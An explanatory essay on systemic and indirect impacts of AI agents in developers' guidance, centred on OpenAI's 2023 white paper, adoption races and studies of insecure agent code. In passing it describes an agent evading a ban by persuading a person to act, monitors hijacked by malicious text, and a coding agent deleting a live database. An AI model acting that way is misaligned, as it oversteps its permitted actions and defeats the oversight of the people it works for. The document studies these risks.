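# Systemic and indirect impacts of AI agents in developers' guidance documents

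## What is an indirect impact of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a complex goal over many steps with limited direct supervision. While a chatbot can suggest a recipe, an agent can find shops that sell the ingredients, place the order and arrange delivery. An indirect, or systemic, impact of agents is an effect that results from the use of many agents and from society's reaction to them. For example, thousands of firms might each hand some clerical work to agents. Clerks could then find it harder to get a job, even though no single agent or firm had harmed them.

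Companies that develop AI models publish advice on building and using agents safely, and most of it concerns harm that one agent does to identifiable people. In December 2023, OpenAI published a white paper called *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave similar advice and also named four indirect impacts that they expected society would have to act on.

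### An agent and the parties behind it

No sharp line divides agents from other AI systems. Shavit and colleagues describe systems as more or less agentic along four dimensions: how difficult and varied their goals are, how complex their environments are, how well they cope with the unexpected, and how much they can do without human help. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found no consensus on a definition. It lists similar characteristics but treats direct action as a separate one, so a system that carries out an intrusion is more of an agent than a chatbot that advises a hacker.

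Developers tend to define agents by how they work. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. For example, an agent that files receipts from a business trip reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then continue based on what it finds. Besides the model, such an agent needs instructions and guardrails (the "harness"), tools such as email or expense software, and an environment to run in. A weakness in any of these can undo the model's good training.

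Three parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model the agent runs on. The system deployer builds and operates the agent, including writing its standing instructions and connecting its tools. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can hold two of these roles. For example, when a software firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI is the model developer, OpenAI and the firm share the role of system deployer, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

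Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how responsibility can be spread among these parties, so that each can blame the others for a loss any of them could have prevented. A user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The system deployer could have required the user's approval before any purchase. The user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system known for mistakes, and even the airline could have required a human's consent to the sale.

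The wasted ticket is a direct harm, meaning a harm traceable to the actions of a particular agent and the parties behind it. An identifiable person lost a known amount of money, and an investigator could trace the loss to whoever was careless. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent such harms.

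### Harm without a malfunction

The ticket was a mistake, but agents that make no mistakes can also leave people worse off. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence from 2022 suggesting that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs in the United States. Such an algorithm is much narrower than an agent, but landlords across a city could give agents the same job. If each agent got its landlord the good return he or she asked for, tenants across the city would pay more, and none of them could point to a transaction that went wrong.

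The remedies in the plane ticket example would do little to help these tenants. A more reliable model would be better at finding the profitable rent. If the system deployer made the agent ask for approval, the landlord would give it. If one landlord stopped using the agent, rent might fall on a few flats, but the rest of the market would stay the same.

Whether a harm counts as indirect depends in part on what the law forbids and on how hard anyone has looked for those responsible. Toner and colleagues note that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have taken an interest in "algorithmic price fixing", in which fairly basic pricing programs respond to one another and produce illegal collusion. Once a court finds collusion, it holds specific defendants responsible for what had looked like a market effect.

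Indirect impacts also require many agents, and when Shavit and colleagues wrote, agents were still of little practical use. Even in May 2024, when participants at the Georgetown workshop asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to be widely adopted without further advances. Those advances came, and in a 2026 study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

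### Accidents, misuse and structure

When Shavit and colleagues introduce indirect impacts, they cite *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by two scholars of AI governance. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common practice of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then concentrates on that step too, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders.

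Their third category was structure, in which a technology makes harm more likely by changing the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, even though it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced a state to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

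A structural risk is a risk that comes from the incentives and environment that AI creates, with no single actor or system at fault. To recognize one, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person or organization had behaved differently. It would have been in the plane ticket example, whereas a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

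AI and its surroundings influence each other. For instance, AI might help one state track another's missile submarines, and the fear of losing them could push the second state to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other examples of AI's effect on structure include labor displacement and the possible strengthening of cyberattack relative to cyberdefense, both of which are also among OpenAI's four impacts. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. A self-driving Uber car killed a person in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they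 felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

The Uber case is also hard to categorize, because the crash was an accident, competition helped to cause it, and particular people had disabled the brake. In a forum discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the researcher Rohin Shah distinguished "accident" from "structural" by blame. People blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, which they call accidents, while "structural" suggests to Shah that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. This distinction fairly describes how people use the words, but it does not settle how to classify mixed cases, and most serious failures probably combine bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives.

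The objection is weaker if structure is a perspective to set beside the other two, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented it. The structural perspective is useful in practice because it helps identify remedies. If one firm's restraint would change little, the firms have to change together. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can make them do so through rules and liability that apply to everyone. No such authority exists between countries, but governments have sometimes coordinated without one, as they did in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

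### Systemic and delayed harms

Chan and colleagues had a background in research on the fairness and accountability of algorithms. Their paper appeared some months before OpenAI's, which follows their use of the term "agentic". They describe a systemic harm as one that pervades society and a delayed harm as one whose cause takes effect only later. Even systems that make low-stakes decisions can cause harms that are both. Each action seems trivial, but together they can be destructive and hard to repair. Safety measures that pick out risky actions, such as requiring human approval for large payments, may miss these harms because none of the individual actions need look risky.

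Agents in particular could make this worse. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it needs less instruction on how to reach its goal, affects the world without a human in between, behaves as if it were built to achieve a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Social media recommendation systems already have some of these characteristics. When a company trains such a system to maximize engagement over the long run, the system can raise its score by changing what users like and believe. Chan and colleagues concede that the evidence on social media's wider harms, such as political polarization, is mixed.

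Chan and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of collective control. Different groups have reasons to delegate more important functions to agents, and each group's decision may reduce control too little to worry that group. The reasoning resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, and Chan and colleagues cite their article on how economic incentives and company culture shape what developers do. They insist, though, that calling a system an agent takes no responsibility away from people. They compare the makers and operators of agents to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

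Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whose different behavior would have reduced the danger, while Chan and colleagues ask how far a harm spreads and when it appears. The two accounts can therefore classify the same harm differently. For example, one company with one product could cause a systemic, delayed harm and be plainly to blame for it.

Sources also define "systemic" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, a scheme close to the one from 2019. Its systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, including effects on the labor market. It covers whether AI favors cyberattackers or defenders under malicious use. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, so a single model could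 pose a systemic risk on its own.

### What developers publish about agents

An agent guidance document is a developer's published advice or principles on building, deploying or using agents safely. Most of its readers are responsible for an agent of their own. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is for product and engineering teams building their first agent, while its *A business leader's guide to working with agents* is for managers and focuses on ready-made agents. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* set out five principles, including human control and privacy protection, which the company hoped would help establish standards for others.

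The most useful parts of a guidance document are its recommended practices, which state an action and the kind of party that should take it, rather than its warnings or general hopes. OpenAI, for example, advises teams to rate each tool their agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its actions are reversible and how much money is at stake, and to use the ratings to trigger further checks.

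Developers also publish other documents that deal with safety. A system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports how one named model performed in tests. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that model's handling of harmful requests with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone building an agent can learn from these documents how the model behaves, but has to work out the precautions separately. A frontier safety framework sets out how a company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policy papers argue for what governments or the industry should do, and economic research, such as Anthropic's study of Claude Code, measures how people use AI and with what effect. A company can therefore study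 job losses at length in its economic research without ever mentioning them to the people who build agents on its models.

OpenAI's 2023 white paper offers guidance on agents to an unusually broad readership. Shavit and colleagues hoped to inform regulation, contracts and the courts as well as the builders of agents. They named four indirect impacts. The first is the adoption race, in which competitors adopt agents before vetting them because they fear falling behind. The second is labor displacement, in which workers lose their jobs, or bargaining power within them, because agents do their tasks. The third is a shift in the offense-defense balance, which is the relative cost and ease of attacking and defending in a domain such as computer security. The fourth is correlated failure, in which many AI systems fail at the same time or in the same way.

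## What did OpenAI's 2023 paper say, and what did it leave out?

The four indirect impacts fill less than three of the white paper's roughly 18 pages. Shavit and colleagues present their main contribution as a set of practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, and most of the paper deals with direct harms like the unwanted plane ticket. They briefly suggest responses to three of the four indirect impacts, but mostly leave unclear who should carry them out.

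### Who answers for a direct harm

The paper's approach to accountability draws on the economics of tort law, the branch of law under which injured people claim compensation. On this view, accountability should make harm rarer and less severe as efficiently as possible. Shavit and colleagues add that an AI system cannot be the only party held accountable for a direct harm.

Other scholars had proposed making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, or writing special regulations for them. Shavit and colleagues think these proposals all address the lack of agreement in society on what a prudent model developer, system deployer or user should do. They want each party to have "baseline best practices". After an agent caused harm, an investigator could compare each party's actions with its baseline. Suppose the baseline required system deployers to get the user's approval for large purchases.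 If the deployer in the cheesecake example had skipped that step, it would be responsible for the ticket. If it had asked, and the user had approved the purchase without looking, responsibility might pass to the user.

The right division of responsibility also depends on the setting. More may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent to diagnose illness, and more on the company when it markets the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool. Shavit and colleagues had no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

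An investigator can use this method only when a party has failed to meet the baseline. A clerk who cannot find work because thousands of firms use agents may be unable to name a firm that failed to meet it. Shavit and colleagues therefore write in their abstract that indirect impacts will probably require additional governance frameworks.

### Seven practices and their open questions

The practices are meant as overlapping layers, so that one may catch an error that another misses. Each comes with a list of open questions.

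1. Evaluate the agent for its task. The system deployer or the user tests the agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Rare errors add up over a long task. For example, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. One early deployer, which was building an agent to troubleshoot problems on Amazon's cloud service, tested the agent's information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. An agent can still do each part well and fail to combine them. One open question is how much testing is enough.

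2. Limit the agent's actions and require approval for some of them. A deployer can ask for the user's consent before a large payment, bar the agent from certain actions altogether, or make it stop from time to time until a human reauthorizes it. An agent might get around a ban by emailing someone and persuading that person to take the forbidden step, so deployers may also need to control its contact with the outside world. It is unclear how to keep hurried users from approving everything.

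3. Set sensible defaults. Model developers can shape the agent to assume, for instance, that users would rather not spend money, and to ask when a goal is unclear. An agent that asks too often becomes tiresome to use and may collect sensitive information. Developers also need to know how to balance defaults that conflict.

4. Make the agent's activity legible. The deployer gives the user a ledger of the agent's actions, along with the reasoning behind them. Language models can write out their reasoning, but early research found that they do not always rely on what they write. The open questions include whether to require agents to reason, and to communicate with each other, in natural language so that humans can audit them.

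5. Monitor the agent automatically. A second AI system reviews the first one's reasoning and actions, faster and more cheaply than a person could. Malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when the monitor reads it, in which case nobody learns of the harm. It is hard to verify a monitor that had similar training to the agent, or that is much less intelligent.

6. Make the agent attributable. Each running agent could carry an identifier that links it to its user. A bank could demand the identifier before a transaction, while low-stakes uses could stay anonymous. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers. Shavit and colleagues ask whether society could adapt existing systems for this purpose, such as the authorities that issue certificates to websites.

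7. Keep the agent interruptible. The user can shut down the agent, and any further agents it has started, at any time. The agent prepares for this in advance. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user stops it, a script tells those two that the meeting may not happen. The open questions include who is responsible when nobody can stop a harmful agent.

The seven lists contain 35 entries in total. Shavit and colleagues warn that the practices are insufficient even for the AI systems of 2023. They also warn that none of the practices covers securing agents against hijacking, which they expected to be a significant challenge. Much of the wording is tentative and describes what parties "could" or "may" do.

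Even so, most of the seven practices give a particular kind of party something to do. A company building an agent in 2023 could have read the section and added an action ledger and an off switch. Attributability does this least well, because the paper does not settle who would issue or check the identifiers.

### The responses to indirect impacts

The section on indirect impacts has a different format, consisting of four short arguments with no list of practices and no open questions. Shavit and colleagues did make some recommendations, however.

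Shavit and colleagues write that their seven practices for individual agents may partly address indirect impacts, but that the rest will probably take industry-wide collaboration and measures across society. Some of these measures might apply to one domain or risk, while others might place general requirements on the use of certain types of agents. They do not say which practices address which impacts, though some matches are easy to see. If every firm had to test its agents to the same standard, a firm would gain less by skipping the tests. Model developers who test whether their models can assist in cyberattacks also learn something about the offense-defense balance. None of the seven practices would do much to help workers who have lost their jobs.

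The discussions of the individual impacts add the following.

| Indirect impact | Suggested response | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption races | None specific to this impact | Not stated |
| Labor displacement | Active policy measures to share the benefits broadly | Not stated, though governments are implied |
| Shifting offense-defense balances | Watch for assumptions that no longer hold, and invest in technology that helps defenders | "Actors" |
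| Correlated failures | Monitor the agent ecosystem for wide-scale problems | Not stated |
| Correlated failures | Make sure that fallback mechanisms can withstand them | Policymakers and "the AI ecosystem" |

The response on labor is the vaguest of these. "Policy measures" could mean retraining, income support or tax changes, which differ greatly in cost and in whom they help, and the paper does not say which a labor ministry should pursue first.

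Shavit and colleagues are clearer about what to do about the offense-defense balance. They recommend differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. But their term "actors" could include a software vendor, a hospital's security team or a defense ministry, which have very different budgets and duties. They also offer no indicator that these actors could use to recognize when a balance had shifted.

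The advice on correlated failures comes closest to a recommended practice, since it names policymakers and gives them an aim. When its agents fail, a firm turns to fallback mechanisms, such as staff who take over by hand. Shavit and colleagues note that concerned employees may struggle to justify the cost of enough staff for a failure that looks hypothetical. This is a good reason to involve policymakers, but they do not say whether policymakers should require spare staff, pay for them or do something else. The advice on monitoring the ecosystem has a similar gap. A deployer can watch its own agents, but somebody would have to combine what many deployers see, and the deployers would need a reason to share it.

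Shavit and colleagues argue that in adoption races, firms may adopt unreliable agents even when each would prefer to go more slowly, so advice to individual firms is unlikely to be enough. Oddly, they propose no specific response to these races. Industry-wide collaboration would be the obvious place to start, but they mention it in their general remarks and not in their discussion of the races.

### Systemic concerns elsewhere in the paper

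Some of the paper's more concrete material on systemic problems is in its section on practices, including a passage on the cost of monitoring. If a deployer checks everything an agent writes with the same model that runs the agent, computing costs may double, and they rise further if the monitor also writes out its reasoning. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss misbehavior by a more capable agent. Shavit and colleagues therefore expect that deployers in competitive markets may feel pressure to cut monitoring so they can undercut each other.

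This is close to an adoption race, except that the firms compete by weakening a safeguard rather than by adopting agents early. A practice written for one party can depend on what its rivals do, because a deployer that follows the advice on monitoring may lose customers to one that ignores it. The paper contains no remedy, and none of its four open questions on monitoring is about price.

Shavit and colleagues also suggest that it may be desirable to shut down agents automatically when signs of risk, such as a sudden influx of new jobs from unknown accounts, cross a threshold. Stock markets have similar circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The system deployer and the operator of the data center or chips would be the parties able to shut agents down. They would need to know roughly what jobs they were running, which could threaten users' privacy.

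This proposal is more specific than anything in the discussion of correlated failures, because it includes a trigger, an action and parties who could carry it out. Shavit and colleagues do not mention it in that discussion, although it could limit a failure spreading among agents. However, halting many agents at once would also interrupt every service that depended on them. Shavit and colleagues raise a related worry that certain agents could become impossible to turn off, like the banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very serious consequences.

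In the section on practices, Shavit and colleagues note that the difficulty of evaluating self-driving cars under unexpected conditions significantly slowed their deployment, and that agents might face a similar delay. In the section on indirect impacts, however, they expect competitors to go ahead without proper vetting. Both could be right for different markets, since a delay seems more likely where a regulator or a large customer can insist on tests than where nobody can.

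The paper's broadest systemic idea appears in its section on benefits, where Shavit and colleagues call agenticness, the degree to which a system is agentic, an "impact multiplier". They mean that the effects of AI in general are likely to be more frequent, more pronounced and earlier as systems become more agentic. Their examples are mostly hopeful, such as faster scientific progress and perhaps a society where people need to work less. But they also note that steam engines and electricity, which vastly raised living standards over time, significantly harmed many who lived through the change, particularly people with less power.

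The same multiplier would apply to the four indirect impacts. If the idea is right, much of what agents do to jobs or cybersecurity is to speed up and enlarge effects that AI would have had anyway. This makes it harder to decide which remedies belong in guidance on agents and which in economic or security policy.

### The research grants

Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered grants for research on questions the paper left open. The call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), was open from December 14, 2023 to January 20, 2024. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 per project, and projects were to last three to eight months. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academic, nonprofit and independent researchers and excluded commercial products.

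The call invited work on both direct and indirect impacts, but its eight areas of interest focused mostly on direct ones. The first seven were the seven practices, nearly all with specific questions for researchers. The eighth covered indirect impacts. It listed the four impacts, added over-reliance on agents as a separate concern, and allowed for other effects the paper had not discussed. OpenAI asked for research on how to prepare for these effects but posed no specific questions about them.

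The timetable probably favored the practices too. OpenAI was particularly interested in solutions that could influence the immediate development of agents, for example within 12 months. A small team could build and test a way to interrupt an agent in that time, but it would have had more trouble measuring agents' effect on employment, since agents were still of little practical use. Theoretical work on indirect effects was possible, but it would have had to compete with proposals to build tools.

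The program was also small compared with another that OpenAI was running, the Superalignment Fast Grants, which funded research on how humans can steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves. UMBC's *OpenAI research grants*, a notice to researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised both programs. The Superalignment grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, so the smallest matched the largest grant for work on agents.

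It is unclear which projects received the money for research on agents, or whether any studied indirect effects. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on February 9, 2024, but neither the call nor the paper's web page lists the funded projects.

The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, gives a partial answer. It lists 22 grants, which account for all of the $7.6 million the nonprofit reported giving that year. Fourteen, worth about $4.9 million, are labeled "Superalignment Research Grant", and none of the 22 labels refers to agents. Only four grants were for $100,000 or less, the agent program's maximum grant. Three of these were for an economic opportunity prize, small-scale farming and a school tutoring product, and the fourth was an "OpenAI Foundation Day Grant".

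The nonprofit therefore probably did not pay for the agent program in 2024. The program may still have made awards, because the list covers only the nonprofit's own grants and OpenAI's for-profit companies could have paid for them. The listed grant most closely related to indirect impacts was $500,000 to Operation Hope for research on AI and economic opportunity, five times the maximum for an agent project.

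The nonprofit also gave $1 million to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund. In December 2024 Meridian Prime published *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, a call for research on cryptographic methods for giving agents lasting identities and on ways to detect tampering with them. Meridian Prime included OpenAI's white paper in the relevant literature. It thus used the paper for attributability, one of the paper's seven practices, rather than for an indirect impact.

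## Do competitors adopt agents before they are safe to rely on?

An adoption race is a race to use agents, unlike the better-known race among AI laboratories to build them. Shavit and colleagues had in mind private firms and governments, which could race to adopt agents even if a single laboratory supplied them all. The works they cite on governments mostly concern military uses such as autonomous weapons. Some companies are in both races. Anthropic sells models to other firms, and it said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026).

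An agent can do a task well on average and still fail in rare but important cases, which a firm in a hurry may miss or ignore. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a software company that thinks its competitor is using coding agents without human supervision. The agents build new features quickly, but their code occasionally contains serious security flaws. The company copies its competitor to avoid losing customers, other firms do the same, and all of them become vulnerable to serious cyberattacks. The company only has to believe that its competitor has stopped supervising its agents, so a rumor or a boastful press release could be enough to set off this chain of events.

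### A game with two firms

Suppose two software companies must each decide whether to vet an agent's code before releasing it. This table uses invented numbers to show what each company earns.

| | Firm B vets | Firm B skips vetting |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A vets** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **Firm A skips vetting** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B vets, A earns 10 by vetting and 13 by skipping, because it releases features sooner and takes some of B's customers. If B skips, A earns 6 by vetting and 8 by skipping. Skipping pays A more whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both vetted.

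Now suppose a firm must pay 4 whenever it skips vetting. If B vets, A earns 9 by skipping and 10 by vetting. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 6 by vetting. Vetting is now the better choice in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both firms vet, and each earns 10 without paying the charge.

The charge has to exceed 3, the amount a firm gains by skipping vetting when its rival vets. At 2.5, one firm would vet and the other would skip, because a firm would earn more by skipping if its rival vetted (10.5 against 10) but less if its rival skipped (5.5 against 6). The charge also has to apply to both firms. If only A faced it, A would vet, B would skip, and A would earn 6, less than it earned when neither vetted.

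If the charge takes the form of damages after a failure, a firm will weigh the expected cost, which is 4 for a one-in-ten chance of paying 40. But a firm that has never seen its agent fail might put the chance at one in twenty. Its expected cost would then be 2, which is too low to stop it from skipping vetting when its rival vets. Rare failures can therefore weaken liability as a remedy, as well as tempt firms to skip vetting.

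### What the laboratories' race adds

Shavit and colleagues support their example by citing *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper, written while all three were at OpenAI, is about companies that develop AI. A developer can get ahead by spending less on safety, which gives its rivals a reason to spend less too. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in this way. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The charge of 4 represents this cost in the game. They thought these forces were weaker for AI, partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and partly because much of the harm falls on people who never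 bought it.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the game. Cooperation is easier when everyone gains a lot from mutual care (the 10s), when a firm loses little by being careful alone (6 instead of 8), when it gains little by being careless alone (13 instead of 10), and when everyone suffers if all are careless (the 8s). The fifth factor is trust, which is not enough in this game because even a firm certain that its rival would vet could earn 3 more by skipping. If skipping against a careful rival earned only 9, trust would matter a great deal, because each firm would want to match the other. It would vet if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to vet.

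Askell and colleagues assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be false, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and build on its research. The advantage is probably less certain for firms that adopt agents than for firms that build them. A bank that waits a year can buy a better agent and learn from other banks' outages, though it may lose some customers in the meantime.

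### Security flaws in code that works

Controlled studies support the claim that an agent's code can look fine and still be unsafe. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to fill in a function, write whole files or rebuild a large part of a project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and a separate set attacked it. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%, and the weakest on 16.4%.

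One of the failures shows why a company might not notice them. The model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a component that imports archives of files. It ran its own checks, fixed a bug, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the component worked. It failed all four security tests because the code would create any program objects an uploaded file specified, which an attacker could exploit. Anyone who tried the feature with ordinary files would have been satisfied. In the 2023 argument, firms overlook failures because they are rare, whereas these failures were common and a user would overlook them because the code did its job.

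Two earlier studies had similar results. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agents' working code had exploitable vulnerabilities. That study used 186 Python tasks made from past security fixes, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) tested five agents on 105 tasks in C and C++, and the best agent produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of them.

These percentages are not rates for everyday programming, because the researchers chose places where a serious flaw had already occurred, and Wu and colleagues favored the harder cases. It is also unclear how agents compare with human programmers, since *SecureVibeBench* recreates situations in which human developers had introduced the flaws. CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, made a more direct comparison. Nolan reports that it examined 470 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a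 software project) and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI. However, the company counted issues of all kinds, and it has an interest in the result.

Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. For three of them, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, reaching 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share with working code hardly changed. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only 1.1 points. Most tasks remained insecure even with the reminder, so vetting is still necessary. But adding a sentence to its instructions does not put a firm at a disadvantage to its rivals, so developers who leave it out are more likely to have overlooked it than to be responding to competition.

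### Failures in live systems

Documented incidents show that people do let agents change important systems without checking their work. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course material. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent had confused the real system with duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon Web Services. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Nolan does not mention any pressure from competitors.

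Amazon itself is a better test, because it has powerful competitors and, as Fortune (2026) reported from the Financial Times, had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. In December 2025, its cloud division had an outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, according to GeekWire. Only one service went down, but Amazon moved to require peer review for access to live systems, The Stack reported.

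A dispute over outages on Amazon's retail website followed in March 2026. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting and reported that a reference to AI was missing from the later one. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI. It also denied introducing new approval requirements. If Amazon is right, the outages are poor evidence about agents' code. Neither account shows whether engineers skipped checks because of competition or to save themselves work.

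Survey evidence suggests that such incidents are widespread. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the previous six months, 81% had had an incident or outage in a live system that they linked to AI coding tools. Their teams released 35% of AI-generated code before fully understanding it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and it covered only companies with complex, mission-critical systems, where trouble is more likely. Some of the incidents may also have been minor.

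In the same survey, 79% of leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. If these results are typical, a firm that skips vetting may gain little time on its rivals, and the 13 in the game is too high. Firms could still race, because they act on what they think their rivals are gaining.

### How much agent code do people review?

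Firms racing to adopt agents would probably cut back on code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change before it is merged. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review.

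The gap between agents and humans is smaller than that figure suggests. In projects with pull requests from both, 71.1% of the agents' requests and 65.5% of the humans' received a review. AI did much of this reviewing. Of the reviewed requests, humans alone reviewed 8.1% of those from agents and 25.2% of those from humans. But people and AI often reviewed the agents' requests together. Including these joint reviews, the published figures imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' requests and 31% of all the humans'. Some of these people may have done very little reviewing, since about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were commands to an AI assistant, compared with under 2% on humans' requests.

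Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found evidence that review had recovered. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that were merged into projects had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for human-written requests. This is hard to reconcile with a race in which checking gets steadily weaker. But for 40.1% of the agents' requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for requests from humans. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

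AI review seems to be a weak replacement for human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. Contributors also abandoned more of the AI-reviewed requests. These differences could partly reflect which requests people chose to review, and a merged request is not necessarily secure.

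Most of this evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, many of which have no customers to lose. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers about commercial work in 2026. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Some of the others may have left the checking to colleagues or automated tests. Even so, the answers suggest that ignorance does not fully explain why developers skip the check, because many who don't always check know that the code may be wrong.

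### Does fast adoption show a race?

Census Bureau data reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put AI use at 25.0% of US business establishments, up only 0.4 percentage points. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and growth had slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. These figures cover all uses of AI, so the share using agents must be lower. Adoption figures alone also cannot show whether competitors adopt agents before the agents are safe to rely on.

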